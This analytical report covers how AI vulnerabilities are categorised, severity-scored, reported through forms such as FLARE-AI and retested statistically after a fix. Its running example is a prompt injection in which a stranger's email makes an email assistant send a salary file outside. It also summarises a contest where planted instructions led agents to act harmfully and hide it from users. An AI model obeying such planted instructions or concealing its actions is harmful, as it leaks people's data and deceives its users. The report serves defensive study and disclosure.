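CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts AI incidents by harm. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a case qualifies only if it involves an entity that suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The email case would qualify as a loss of privacy, though the developer might dispute the link by arguing that the user gave the assistant too many permissions. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, also classifies harms and would record much the same loss.

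Harm categories are the most useful ones for the employee, but they leave out nearly everything an engineer needs. If the assistant had guessed the recipient's address incorrectly, with no attacker involved, the harm could be identical but the repair would be completely different. In the AI Incident Database, labels from CSET's scheme are optional and editors fill them in inconsistently, so a count of privacy harms there mostly covers the incidents that editors have labelled.

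### AVID's mixed scheme

AVID, the small database that accepts reports of flaws in models, classifies weaknesses, attacks and harms in one scheme. The scheme has three domains (security, ethics and performance), each divided into categories and subcategories. A second view places the problem at one of six stages, from understanding the business need to deployment. One report describes a model that rated the sentiment of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. AVID classifies this as an ethics problem, specifically one of bias and group fairness, and places it at the deployment stage, although the database concentrates on problems from development.

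The salary leak belongs in the security domain, but choosing a subcategory is harder. "Exfiltration" doesn't fit because its subcategories are about stealing the model or reconstructing its training data. "Information leak" is closer, but it comes under over-permissive programming interfaces, and the attacker used ordinary email. Privacy is also hard to place, because the review's description of the three domains puts it under ethics, while the AVID matrix it reproduces has a privacy category under performance.

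Pispa and Halunen found some AVID categories too broad, such as "environmental safety", and others too narrow, such as "excessive queries". They also asked what the vulnerability is when a system merely can't explain its decisions. They propose classifying a vulnerability in three steps, by where in the system's life it arises, which property it undermines, and how far the system departs from its intended behaviour. The email case would be classified under deployment and then privacy. The third step is difficult because the scale distinguishes actions inside the system's normal bounds from those outside them, and the assistant is meant to send files by email.

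### Whether different people choose the same category

Consistency can be measured by having several people classify the same reports separately and counting how often they match. There appear to be no published results of this kind for ATLAS, AVID, the OWASP lists or NIST's attack taxonomy. Pispa and Halunen tried their scheme on two known vulnerabilities, but that only shows how they would use it themselves. The IBM record is evidence that wrong CWE codes get published, but it doesn't show how often.

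In Maugeri's count of AI-related CVEs, one language model proposed a label and another checked it. This may catch mistakes, but the second model had seen the proposed label, so its judgment wasn't independent. The models' agreement is therefore weak evidence that a third model or a person would choose the same label.

A proper test would also need to account for chance agreement. Suppose two analysts each label 90 of 100 reports as prompt injection, picking those 90 at random. They would still agree on about 82 reports, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here 82% agreement would give a kappa of 0, and 91% would give only 0.5. "Prompt injection" is such a common label for AI flaws that two careless analysts could appear to agree very well without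 this correction.

### How CVSS turns answers into a number

Severity scores have at least had more study. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS, and many records still use version 3.1. For a flaw whose damage stays within one system, its base formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

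C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none, and a flaw with no impact on any of the three scores 0 overall. The other letters describe the attack. AV is where the attacker can launch the attack from, and is 0.85 if that is anywhere on a network. AC is the attack's complexity, and is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. PR is the access the attacker needs beforehand, and is 0.85 if none is needed. UI is whether another person has to do something for the attack to work, and is 0.85 if not and 0.62 if so.

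If the only loss in the email case is a high loss of confidentiality, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. A stranger can attack over the network without an account, so attack vector (AV) and privileges required (PR) are both 0.85. The values of the remaining metrics are debatable.

| How the analyst reads the attack | Impact + exploitability | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, no user interaction | 3.60 + 3.89 | 7.5 | High |
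| Low complexity, and the user's request for a summary counts as interaction | 3.60 + 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium |
| High complexity because the attack is unreliable, no user interaction | 3.60 + 2.22 | 5.9 | Medium |
| High complexity and user interaction | 3.60 + 1.62 | 5.3 | Medium |

These analysts agree about what happened but disagree about whether asking for a summary of the morning's mail counts as "interaction" and whether an attack that sometimes fails is "complex". The second question is particularly hard to settle for language models. If the message works one time in ten, the attacker can send ten messages with almost no effort, so low complexity seems the better answer. But an analyst could reasonably point out that success depends on something the attacker doesn't control.

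In version 3.1, the analyst also judges scope, which is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If the analyst treats the file store as separate from the assistant, a slightly different formula applies and the score rises from 7.5 to 8.6.

The standard answers for Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed the memory of a large share of the world's web servers, are the same as those in the first row, so it also scores 7.5. CVSS rates what one successful attack does to one system, so the number of systems affected doesn't affect the base score.

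### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, is meant to clarify several of these questions. It separates the defences an attacker has to overcome from conditions that merely have to be present. User interaction can now be classed as passive, as when someone opens their mail, or active. Two sets of impact questions replace scope, one for the vulnerable system and one for any systems beyond it. OWASP considers the second set particularly important for AI agents, because a compromised agent can often reach other agents and services.

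Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) drops the simple formula used in earlier versions. It sorts combinations of answers about a vulnerability into groups that experts ranked by severity, looks up a score for the group and then adjusts it. An outsider can still recompute the result with a public calculator, but can no longer see from a formula how much each answer contributed.

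The two versions can give different scores for the same flaw. With low complexity and no user interaction, the email leak scores 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.7 under version 4.0. Amazon scored the Kiro Web flaw 8.8 under version 3.1 and 7.5 under 4.0. The score for a second prompt injection record, for a monitoring product called OpsTree REMS, rose from 4.3 to 5.3. A developer could therefore appear to have less severe flaws than a competitor by quoting scores from a different version.

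### How much ordinary scorers disagree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. Respondents disagreed on some of the questions even for very common types of vulnerability, including the top three in CWE's 2022 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time. Most respondents knew about the problems with CVSS and still found it useful.

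The study covered ordinary software flaws, which analysts have scored for decades. Analysts seem unlikely to score AI flaws more consistently, because they also have to decide what counts as user interaction when an assistant acts by itself.

CISA adds a simpler assessment to many CVE records. It records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether success would give partial or total control. For Kiro Web, CISA found no exploitation, judged that the attack could not be automated, and concluded that success would give total control. This is less precise than a score out of ten, but a reader can see what is in dispute without working through a formula.

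### Severity scales made for AI

OWASP's AI scoring system, AIVSS, starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to how much freedom the AI agent has. The analyst rates ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory across sessions, each at 0, 0.5 or 1. In version 0.8, the calculation is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

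The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. If the email assistant's factors add up to 5, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 0.63. Adding that to 8.7 gives an unmitigated score of 9.3, which is critical.

The mitigation factor matters far more. It is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The same leak can score 9.3 (critical), 7.7 (high) or 6.3 (medium), depending on how an analyst judges defences that an outsider usually can't inspect. OWASP sensibly tells analysts to assume weak defences unless they can demonstrate better ones. It also describes the CVSS score as a floor, but 6.3 is well below the leak's CVSS score of 8.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional judgement and plans to adjust it with data from real use.

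OWASP's ten worked examples have AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, while their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. AIVSS rates seven of them critical and the other three high. OWASP chose these cases to illustrate serious risks and assumed no mitigation, so scores for real products might be more spread out. But if nearly everything is rated critical, the score won't help buyers much in choosing between products.

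The biggest rise, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for an attack that gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. OWASP reasons that the danger comes mostly from the agent's memory and freedom, so the developer should restrict those first. The example comes from "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", the same category in which OWASP describes an attack very like the salary leak. Two flaws with the same label can therefore start from CVSS scores as different as 2.1 and 8.7.

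In a December 2025 survey, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks, which doesn't test whether two people would score the same flaw alike. The average ratings differed by at most 31% of the available range. OWASP interprets this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but it could equally mean that the contributors found them hard to tell apart.

An earlier draft of the scoring method, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, multiplied nine AI-specific factors, including ethical implications and governance. If all nine were 0.5, the product would be about 0.002, and if any one were zero, the product would be zero. The current version adds its factors together and covers different ones, so an AIVSS score means little without a version number.

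Developers' own scales use different criteria again. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide to triaging AI security issues at Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification with three new categories, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss a flaw's impact in the same terms. The email case would probably come under "inference manipulation", which Microsoft defines as changing a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, and describes the classification as guidelines for triage. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes for others, has its own priority levels. Its *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* places excessive agency at P2, the second-highest level.

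In 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors rate how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. They add up the ratings to get a level. They may raise that level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If attackers gain nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other ratings. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

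A CVSS base score is supposed to stay the same over time, while a CJS level depends on what other tools can do on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This approach makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a jailbreak's rating can fall to CJS-0 even if the model's behavior hasn't changed, so a lower rating isn't evidence that the model was fixed.

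The scales also differ in what they cover. The salary leak probably falls outside Anthropic's scale, because the stranger gained a file but no new ability to hack. The OpsTree REMS flaw, rated medium, lets a user extract the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Anthropic doesn't treat such extraction as a cybersecurity risk in its own models, and publishes their instructions. Both positions are reasonable, since revealing instructions does little harm if they are already public, but a count of "medium-severity AI flaws" would depend on which position the counter took.

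Anthropic's draft includes no test of whether different assessors reach the same level, but such a test should be possible. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers can report these jailbreaks to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish them once they have coordinated the timing. They could also publish their own ratings, which anyone could then compare with Anthropic's.

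### Using categories and scores from outside

A score is most useful to an outsider when the developer publishes the answers used to calculate it. CVE records often include these answers as a short string of codes. If the email developer published a score of 5.9, the law firm could see from the string that the developer had rated the attack's complexity as high, and could ask how often the hostile message had worked in testing. If an independent analyst published 7.5, the firm could compare the two strings and see that the analyst and the developer disagreed only about complexity. If the developer published only a rating of "medium", the firm couldn't see which answers to question.

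Categories allow broader comparisons. A regulator could ask every supplier of email assistants for its records under CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, and ask any supplier with no records how it had looked for these weaknesses. Differences in the totals would still be weak evidence about security, partly because staff at different companies may interpret the guidance differently.

Neither the category nor the score can confirm the developer's notice that the leak is fixed. The developer could file the leak under the right weakness, list every relevant ATLAS technique, score it 7.5 and announce a fix while the assistant still sent salary files to strangers. The record's entries would still be valid, because they describe the flaw as someone understood it when they filled in the form. A CVSS base score stays the same even after a successful repair. To find out whether the repair worked, someone has to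 send the assistant the hostile message again.

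## Report forms and machine-readable formats

The person who first noticed the email assistant's leak is the most likely to have the information a tester needs to repeat the attack. The form they fill in largely determines how much of that information reaches anyone else. It could have seven fields or 53, and they may need to fill in a separate one for a developer, a government agency and a public database.

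### From coordinated disclosure to a standard flaw report

Software security has used coordinated disclosure for about thirty years. A researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later by agreement. In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a version for AI, coordinated flaw disclosure, which covers safety problems such as biased output as well as security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues build on this work in FLARE-AI and explain why the software process fits AI awkwardly. A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so there is no clear line between an exploited model and an unexploited one. Most people also use models through a company's servers, so after a fix they may be unable to show that the flaw existed.

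Hundreds of people tried the idea in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They received a document describing the model's purpose and submitted reports through a dedicated platform. The reports had to be statistically valid, and an independent panel settled disputes. A report on the email assistant that met this standard would include how many times the tester sent the hostile message and how often the file leaked.

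The next step was a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its case for protecting outside researchers, standardising their reports and building shared infrastructure to coordinate them. The infrastructure would include a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to the developers they affect. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the team also wanted developers to report what they had done about flaws. The record would then have included a developer's claim to have fixed a flaw, next to the report that prompted the fix.

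FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a website that implements part of that plan. Its developers released it as a demo on 1 July 2026.

### What twelve existing systems collect

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, chosen because they are the most discussed in the field. Four belong to developers: one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI. Three belong to security organisations: CISA, MITRE's ATLAS team, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and suppliers coordinate disclosure. The other five are AVID, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, the OECD's reporting framework, and 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that rewards people for finding AI flaws. The sample does not include Microsoft's programme or any Chinese developer's.

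OpenAI's form for security bugs is the shortest, with seven fields, four of them required. The MITRE ATLAS form is the longest, with 53 fields, 15 of them required. CISA's form has the most required fields, between 18 and 20 depending on the answers. A longer form doesn't always collect a wider range of information. By the survey's count, the OECD form's 29 fields cover 21 kinds of information, while the 53 ATLAS fields cover 19.

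Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, so an employee who wants to report the salary leak without the boss finding out would have few choices. Nine provide some way of making a report public, and eight have a stated process for coordinating with other organisations. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

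Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public. Report recipients told the researchers that this information was critical for deciding what to handle first, since attackers can exploit a published flaw immediately.

Reporters may also struggle to choose a form. OpenAI has one for objectionable content and another for security bugs, and a user whose assistant had leaked payroll data by email could reasonably pick either. Google divides attacks on prompts into four categories but accepts only three of them in its bug programme. If the same attack works on several companies' models, the reporter has to start a new report for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wants to tell a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

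The survey compares forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. Of the forms compared, FLARE-AI covers the most kinds of information, with 22. The same people designed FLARE-AI and chose the criteria, so this result is better evidence of their aims than of the form's quality.

### Why a model's name is too little

In their standard fields, most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name, which isn't enough to repair a flaw. "Claude", for example, covers several model families, each with its own versions and with modes such as extended thinking. People reach these models through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface (API), or inside another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor. Each product can add its own instructions, tools and filters, so the same model may leak a file in one product and have no access to files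 in another.

If the user of the email assistant reports only the name of the model behind it, an engineer might send the hostile message to that model through the API, where it has no inbox to search and no way to send anything. Nothing would leak, and the engineer could close the report in good faith. If the engineer tested a newer version of the right product, the attack might fail because of an unrelated change and start working again after the next update.

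Even when the user can't see the version, the developer can often look it up if the report identifies the session in which the flaw appeared. Developers therefore asked the FLARE-AI team for session identifiers, preferably as automatically generated links so that nobody has to copy a code by hand. They also asked for the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

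A form can have the right fields and still get unclear answers. The sample report that Longpre and colleagues publish describes an attack that recovered some of the internal weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", and the system's name is "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three routes of access. Software could read this file and send it to the right company, but an engineer there would still have to work out from the description which models the reporter had attacked, and by what route.

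### Filling in a FLARE-AI report

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and accepts no submission, because possessing or sending the material can be a crime, even as evidence. The other two answers determine the type of report. The salary leak did harm and had an attacker, so it is a security incident. If a researcher had found the flaw before anyone used it, it would be a vulnerability report.

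These answers also determine which questions appear later. For instance, questions about the attacker's methods appear only when an attack is plausible. The process has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, and a reporter who doesn't know which system was involved can choose "unknown".

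The main entries for the salary leak might look like this. The details are invented, and the last four rows are optional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | Yes |
| Could someone with bad intent use the flaw? | Yes |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| System | The email assistant, used through its website; version unknown |
| Description | A stranger's email contained instructions to find the salary file and send it to an outside address. The assistant followed them while summarising the inbox. |
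| Impact | Loss of privacy |
| Time | 3 March, 8.40 a.m. |
| Session | Link from the assistant's history |
| Steps to reproduce | Stranger's email attached. On a test account with a dummy file, 3 of 10 attempts leaked it. |
| People affected | Everyone on the payroll |
| Disclosure | Not yet public; the reporter plans to publish within 30 days |

The optional rows contain nearly everything needed to test the developer's later claim to have fixed the problem. A report without them would still be valid and FLARE-AI could still send it out, but the recipient would know only that a stranger's email had caused a leak. Longpre and colleagues made this trade-off deliberately. The researchers they consulted warned that too many compulsory fields would discourage reporting, while the organisations that receive reports wanted as much detail as possible.

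At the end, FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report, a file with fixed, labelled fields that software can sort, forward and compare. The file is in a format called JSON-LD. JSON is plain text in which every value has a label, such as "version" followed by "unknown". "LD" stands for linked data, which ties each label to a published definition so that software can check whether two databases use it in the same sense. FLARE-AI takes general labels such as "author" from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites already use, and adds its own for AI. It can also convert reports into the formats of organisations such as CERT/CC and AVID. A label may lose precision in the conversion, as with other mappings between taxonomies.

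The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone. By default, FLARE-AI stores nothing on its own servers, so attackers have no central collection of unrepaired flaws to steal. The reporter can also send the report to recipients chosen from a list of developers, security bodies and databases, some of them already selected based on the report's contents. For the salary leak, the preselected recipients would presumably include the assistant's developer, but could easily miss the company that made the underlying model, because the user may not know which model that is.

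Each report also has its own identifier. A developer's notice could cite it, which would be better than saying only "this is fixed", but it identifies the report rather than the flaw. If 40 users reported the same leak, there could be 40 identifiers, and somebody would have to establish that all the reports described one problem. Security researchers anticipated a similar problem and suggested that the software look for reports with similar meanings, since searching for identical text would miss small variations.

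The design lets recipients send status updates back to the reporter, so the user could eventually learn that the developer considers the flaw repaired, though that update would still be the developer's own statement.

### What FLARE-AI has yet to show

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some security researchers used early versions of the form to report flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option and a description box for each uploaded file. This is good evidence that people with relevant experience examined the form closely. But nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster decisions or more repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Most of the experts also came from North America and Europe.

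In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that systems like this can attract a flood of reports, many about minor issues, and that they need credible organisations behind them. The people who process CVE reports already have too many, and a tool that sends one report to a dozen recipients could make this worse by giving every recipient the same work to do.

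FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare submissions for the EU AI Office or any other regulator, although its developers could add fields for this. A company that sent a FLARE-AI report about the salary leak would still have to find out whether the law required a separate report.

At launch, the demo could route reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a file and a list of places to send it. The clearest sign of progress since then is a connection to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure with suppliers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists will review the reports sent there and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. VINCE appears to be the only connection publicly named, and no figures have been published on how many reports have passed through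 it.

This connection could be valuable because, as project adviser Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon pointed out, a person who reports a flaw in one product isn't usually looking for it in everyone else's. CERT/CC can check other products, issue CVE identifiers, and publish notes that name the affected products. If ten companies had built email assistants on the same model, this route would be the most likely to show that they shared a flaw. Under the CVE rules, though, a developer with authority to number its own vulnerabilities would normally decide first whether to assign an identifier.

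### The OECD's common fields

The OECD approached the problem from governments' perspective. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with four sources that together contained 88 possible criteria: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. The OECD kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that supplied important missing details, for a total of 29.

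An OECD incident report has seven mandatory fields: a title, a description, supporting material, a severity, a type of harm, an account of how the AI system relates to the incident, and information about the person submitting it. Optional fields include the system's name and version, the developer's name, the date, the country, and the steps to reproduce the incident. Someone could therefore file a complete report on the salary leak without identifying the assistant, which would help a ministry count privacy harms but wouldn't help anyone check the developer's notice.

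This is probably because none of the four sources for the criteria is a list of software vulnerabilities, and the framework is meant to help policymakers see patterns across countries. Under the framework, any country can also make more of the fields mandatory.

Two of the OECD framework's requirements would help readers check claims. Submitters must provide supporting material, whereas evidence files are optional in FLARE-AI. Submitters must also state their relation to the incident, including whether they work for the organisation that developed the system, so readers could tell when a developer had reported its own failure. The developer could enter its repair in an optional field for actions taken, but the framework has no separate field for someone else to confirm that the repair worked.

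Longpre and colleagues report that countries including the Netherlands use the OECD framework to share information internally, but that it is not yet available as a form for the public. The OECD has encouraged national authorities to test the framework, and planned to open its incident monitor to outside submissions in the same format.

### Advisories, standards and drafts

The best-established of these formats, the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), is a standard for machine-readable security advisories about ordinary software. A CSAF file can list individual versions of a product and mark each as affected, fixed or still under investigation. A company with thousands of programs can then use software to compare the file with its own inventory. CERT/CC's vulnerability notes already comply with CSAF, and Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to produce compatible files.

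A CSAF file could carry an advisory about an AI product, but the format suits installed programs better than the email assistant, whose users have no version number to compare with the file. In either case, a "fixed" status is only a claim by whoever wrote the file.

Standards bodies are working on formats specifically for AI. Longpre and colleagues list a project on reporting AI incidents, ISO/IEC AWI 25870, as under development. AWI means "approved work item", an early stage before there is a finished standard to adopt. They also mention work at ETSI, a European standards organisation, but don't name a particular incident format. Researchers have proposed common formats too, though each one adds to the number of formats unless people adopt it. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), for example, starts from the premise that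 existing databases are hard to combine because they record such different details.

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face, asked for comments on a more demanding scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and turn them into advice, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft would oblige members to report certain events, such as a breach of confidential information by an AI system, even if unintentional.

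The salary leak would probably qualify. Under the proposed timetable described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the developer would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. It would publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days "when appropriate", and provide an update on the repair within 90 days. The 90-day update is unusual among these formats because it requires the developer to report on the incident again after the first announcement. But the first report would be confidential, and the developer might decide that a public account wasn't appropriate.

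Outsiders might benefit more from another part of the draft, which would let SAFE publish reusable tests. A law firm could run such a test on its own copy of the assistant without seeing the original report. SAFE is still a proposal, presented as a starting point for discussion.

| Format | What it is for | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Reports of any AI flaw or incident, from anyone | Public demo; a few recipients, with a connection to CERT/CC's platform |
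| OECD framework | Comparing AI incidents across countries | Internal sharing in some countries, including the Netherlands |
| CSAF | Security advisories about products | In use, including for CERT/CC's notes; not specific to AI |
| SAFE | Confidential incident reports between organisations | Draft open for comment |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Reports of AI incidents | Under development |

The US government could encourage the use of one of these formats. The amended version of H.R. 9333, the bill on AI flaw reporting, would have NIST create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight. The U.S. House of Representatives text directs NIST to consider machine-readability and compatibility with existing systems, but doesn't require either or name a format. NIST would have up to three years after enactment to report to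 Congress on the work.

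## Testing a reported vulnerability and its repair

When the user in the sample report sent the hostile message to a test account, the assistant leaked a dummy file on 3 of 10 attempts, which was enough to show that the leak was real. Suppose the developer then announces a repair, the user tries ten more times, and nothing leaks. If the message still worked one time in ten, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing no leaks in ten attempts, so ten attempts are too few to show that the leak is gone.

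### Why an AI flaw is harder to reproduce

Most software bugs behave the same way every time, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same attack can give different results.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. It uses data from a public contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models by planting instructions in emails, code and web pages. In one scenario, a hostile email made an assistant hide an urgent message from its user. The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed against the same model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but an engineer who tried each of those attacks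 only once could have dismissed nearly half of them as false alarms.

Reported success rates also tend to be a little higher than the true rate, because people report attacks that worked. The user's 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was 10%, the next ten attempts would probably produce fewer successes even if the developer had changed nothing.

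Hosted models can also change without notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, states that its figures for older models may come from later versions of them and may differ from those OpenAI published at launch. The developer of the email assistant could change a filter or an instruction without changing the model, so the attack may stop working for reasons unrelated to any repair.

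The third difficulty is that the model may be secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the root cause and demonstrating it on a public model with unrelated data. For the salary leak, a researcher could build a small assistant on a public model, fill its inbox with dummy mail and show that a stranger's instructions make it send files. This would help other developers check their own products if the researcher had found the real cause, but Bieringer and colleagues think finding it may sometimes be impossible.

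Testing a public stand-in would help much less with the developer's notice, because the results can be a poor guide to how the private product behaves. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model with public weights, worked on Opus 4.5.

### What a test has to record

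Another person can repeat a test only if the artifact specifies everything that could change the result. For the salary leak, the artifact might contain these invented entries.

| What to fix | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact identifiers for the product and the model, with the date |
| Settings | Degree of randomness; extended thinking on or off |
| System instructions | The developer's full standing instructions to the model |
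| Tools and permissions | Can read mail, search files and send messages without approval |
| Safeguards | Incoming-mail filter on |
| Inputs | The hostile email, the rest of the test inbox and the user's request |
| Trials | 299, each from a fresh copy of the account |
| Rule for success | The dummy salary file reaches the outside address |

An outsider could supply the inputs and the rule, but usually only the developer knows the system instructions and the exact model version. Bieringer and colleagues recommend making the version identifier available to anyone who reports a problem, including ordinary users.

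Settings that look minor can greatly change test results. In tests of browser agents without safeguards, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with extended thinking and 17.8% without it. For the newer Opus 5, the rates were 3.70% with thinking and 4.30% without. A tester who switched thinking off between two tests of Opus 4.8 could have reported a large improvement even if nothing had been repaired.

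The rule for what counts as a successful attack can matter just as much. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action and also leave no sign of it in the model's final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its published attack success rate is 8.5%, because only about half of those attacks also passed the check on the reply. If the email assistant sent the salary file and then told the user, the attack would have counted as a failure even though the salary data had been exposed.

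Automatic graders also make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these distort a measured rate:

Expected measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other. Testers of the email assistant can mostly avoid this problem by sending the dummy file to an address they control and checking whether it arrives.

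### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the hostile message worked 10% of the time before the repair, and attempts are independent. If p is the success rate, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 attempts this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so a tester who tries 20 times will miss the flaw about one time in eight.

After the repair, the tester sends the message 100 times and nothing leaks. This limits how high the leak rate could plausibly be, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The usual method is to find the rate at which 100 clean trials would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 2.95%, so the tester can report a 95% upper bound of about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, known as the rule of three, gives a quick approximation of this bound.

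Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 trials without a leak to show that the leak rate is below 1%, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one of the 299 trials leaks, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%.

The next table gives the chance of at least one leak, which is both a tester's chance of catching the flaw and an attacker's chance of exploiting it.

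| True success rate | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 299 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 39% |

If a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 10% to 1% per message, an attacker who can send 500 independent messages still has a 99% chance that at least one will work. The repair would protect users mainly if the developer also noticed and blocked the sender during the first few dozen attempts.

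After 100 clean trials, the tester can be confident that something improved, but not that the flaw is gone. If the message still worked 10% of the time, 100 clean trials in a row would happen about three times in 100,000. Claims about small improvements need far more data. Kaur estimates that a tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

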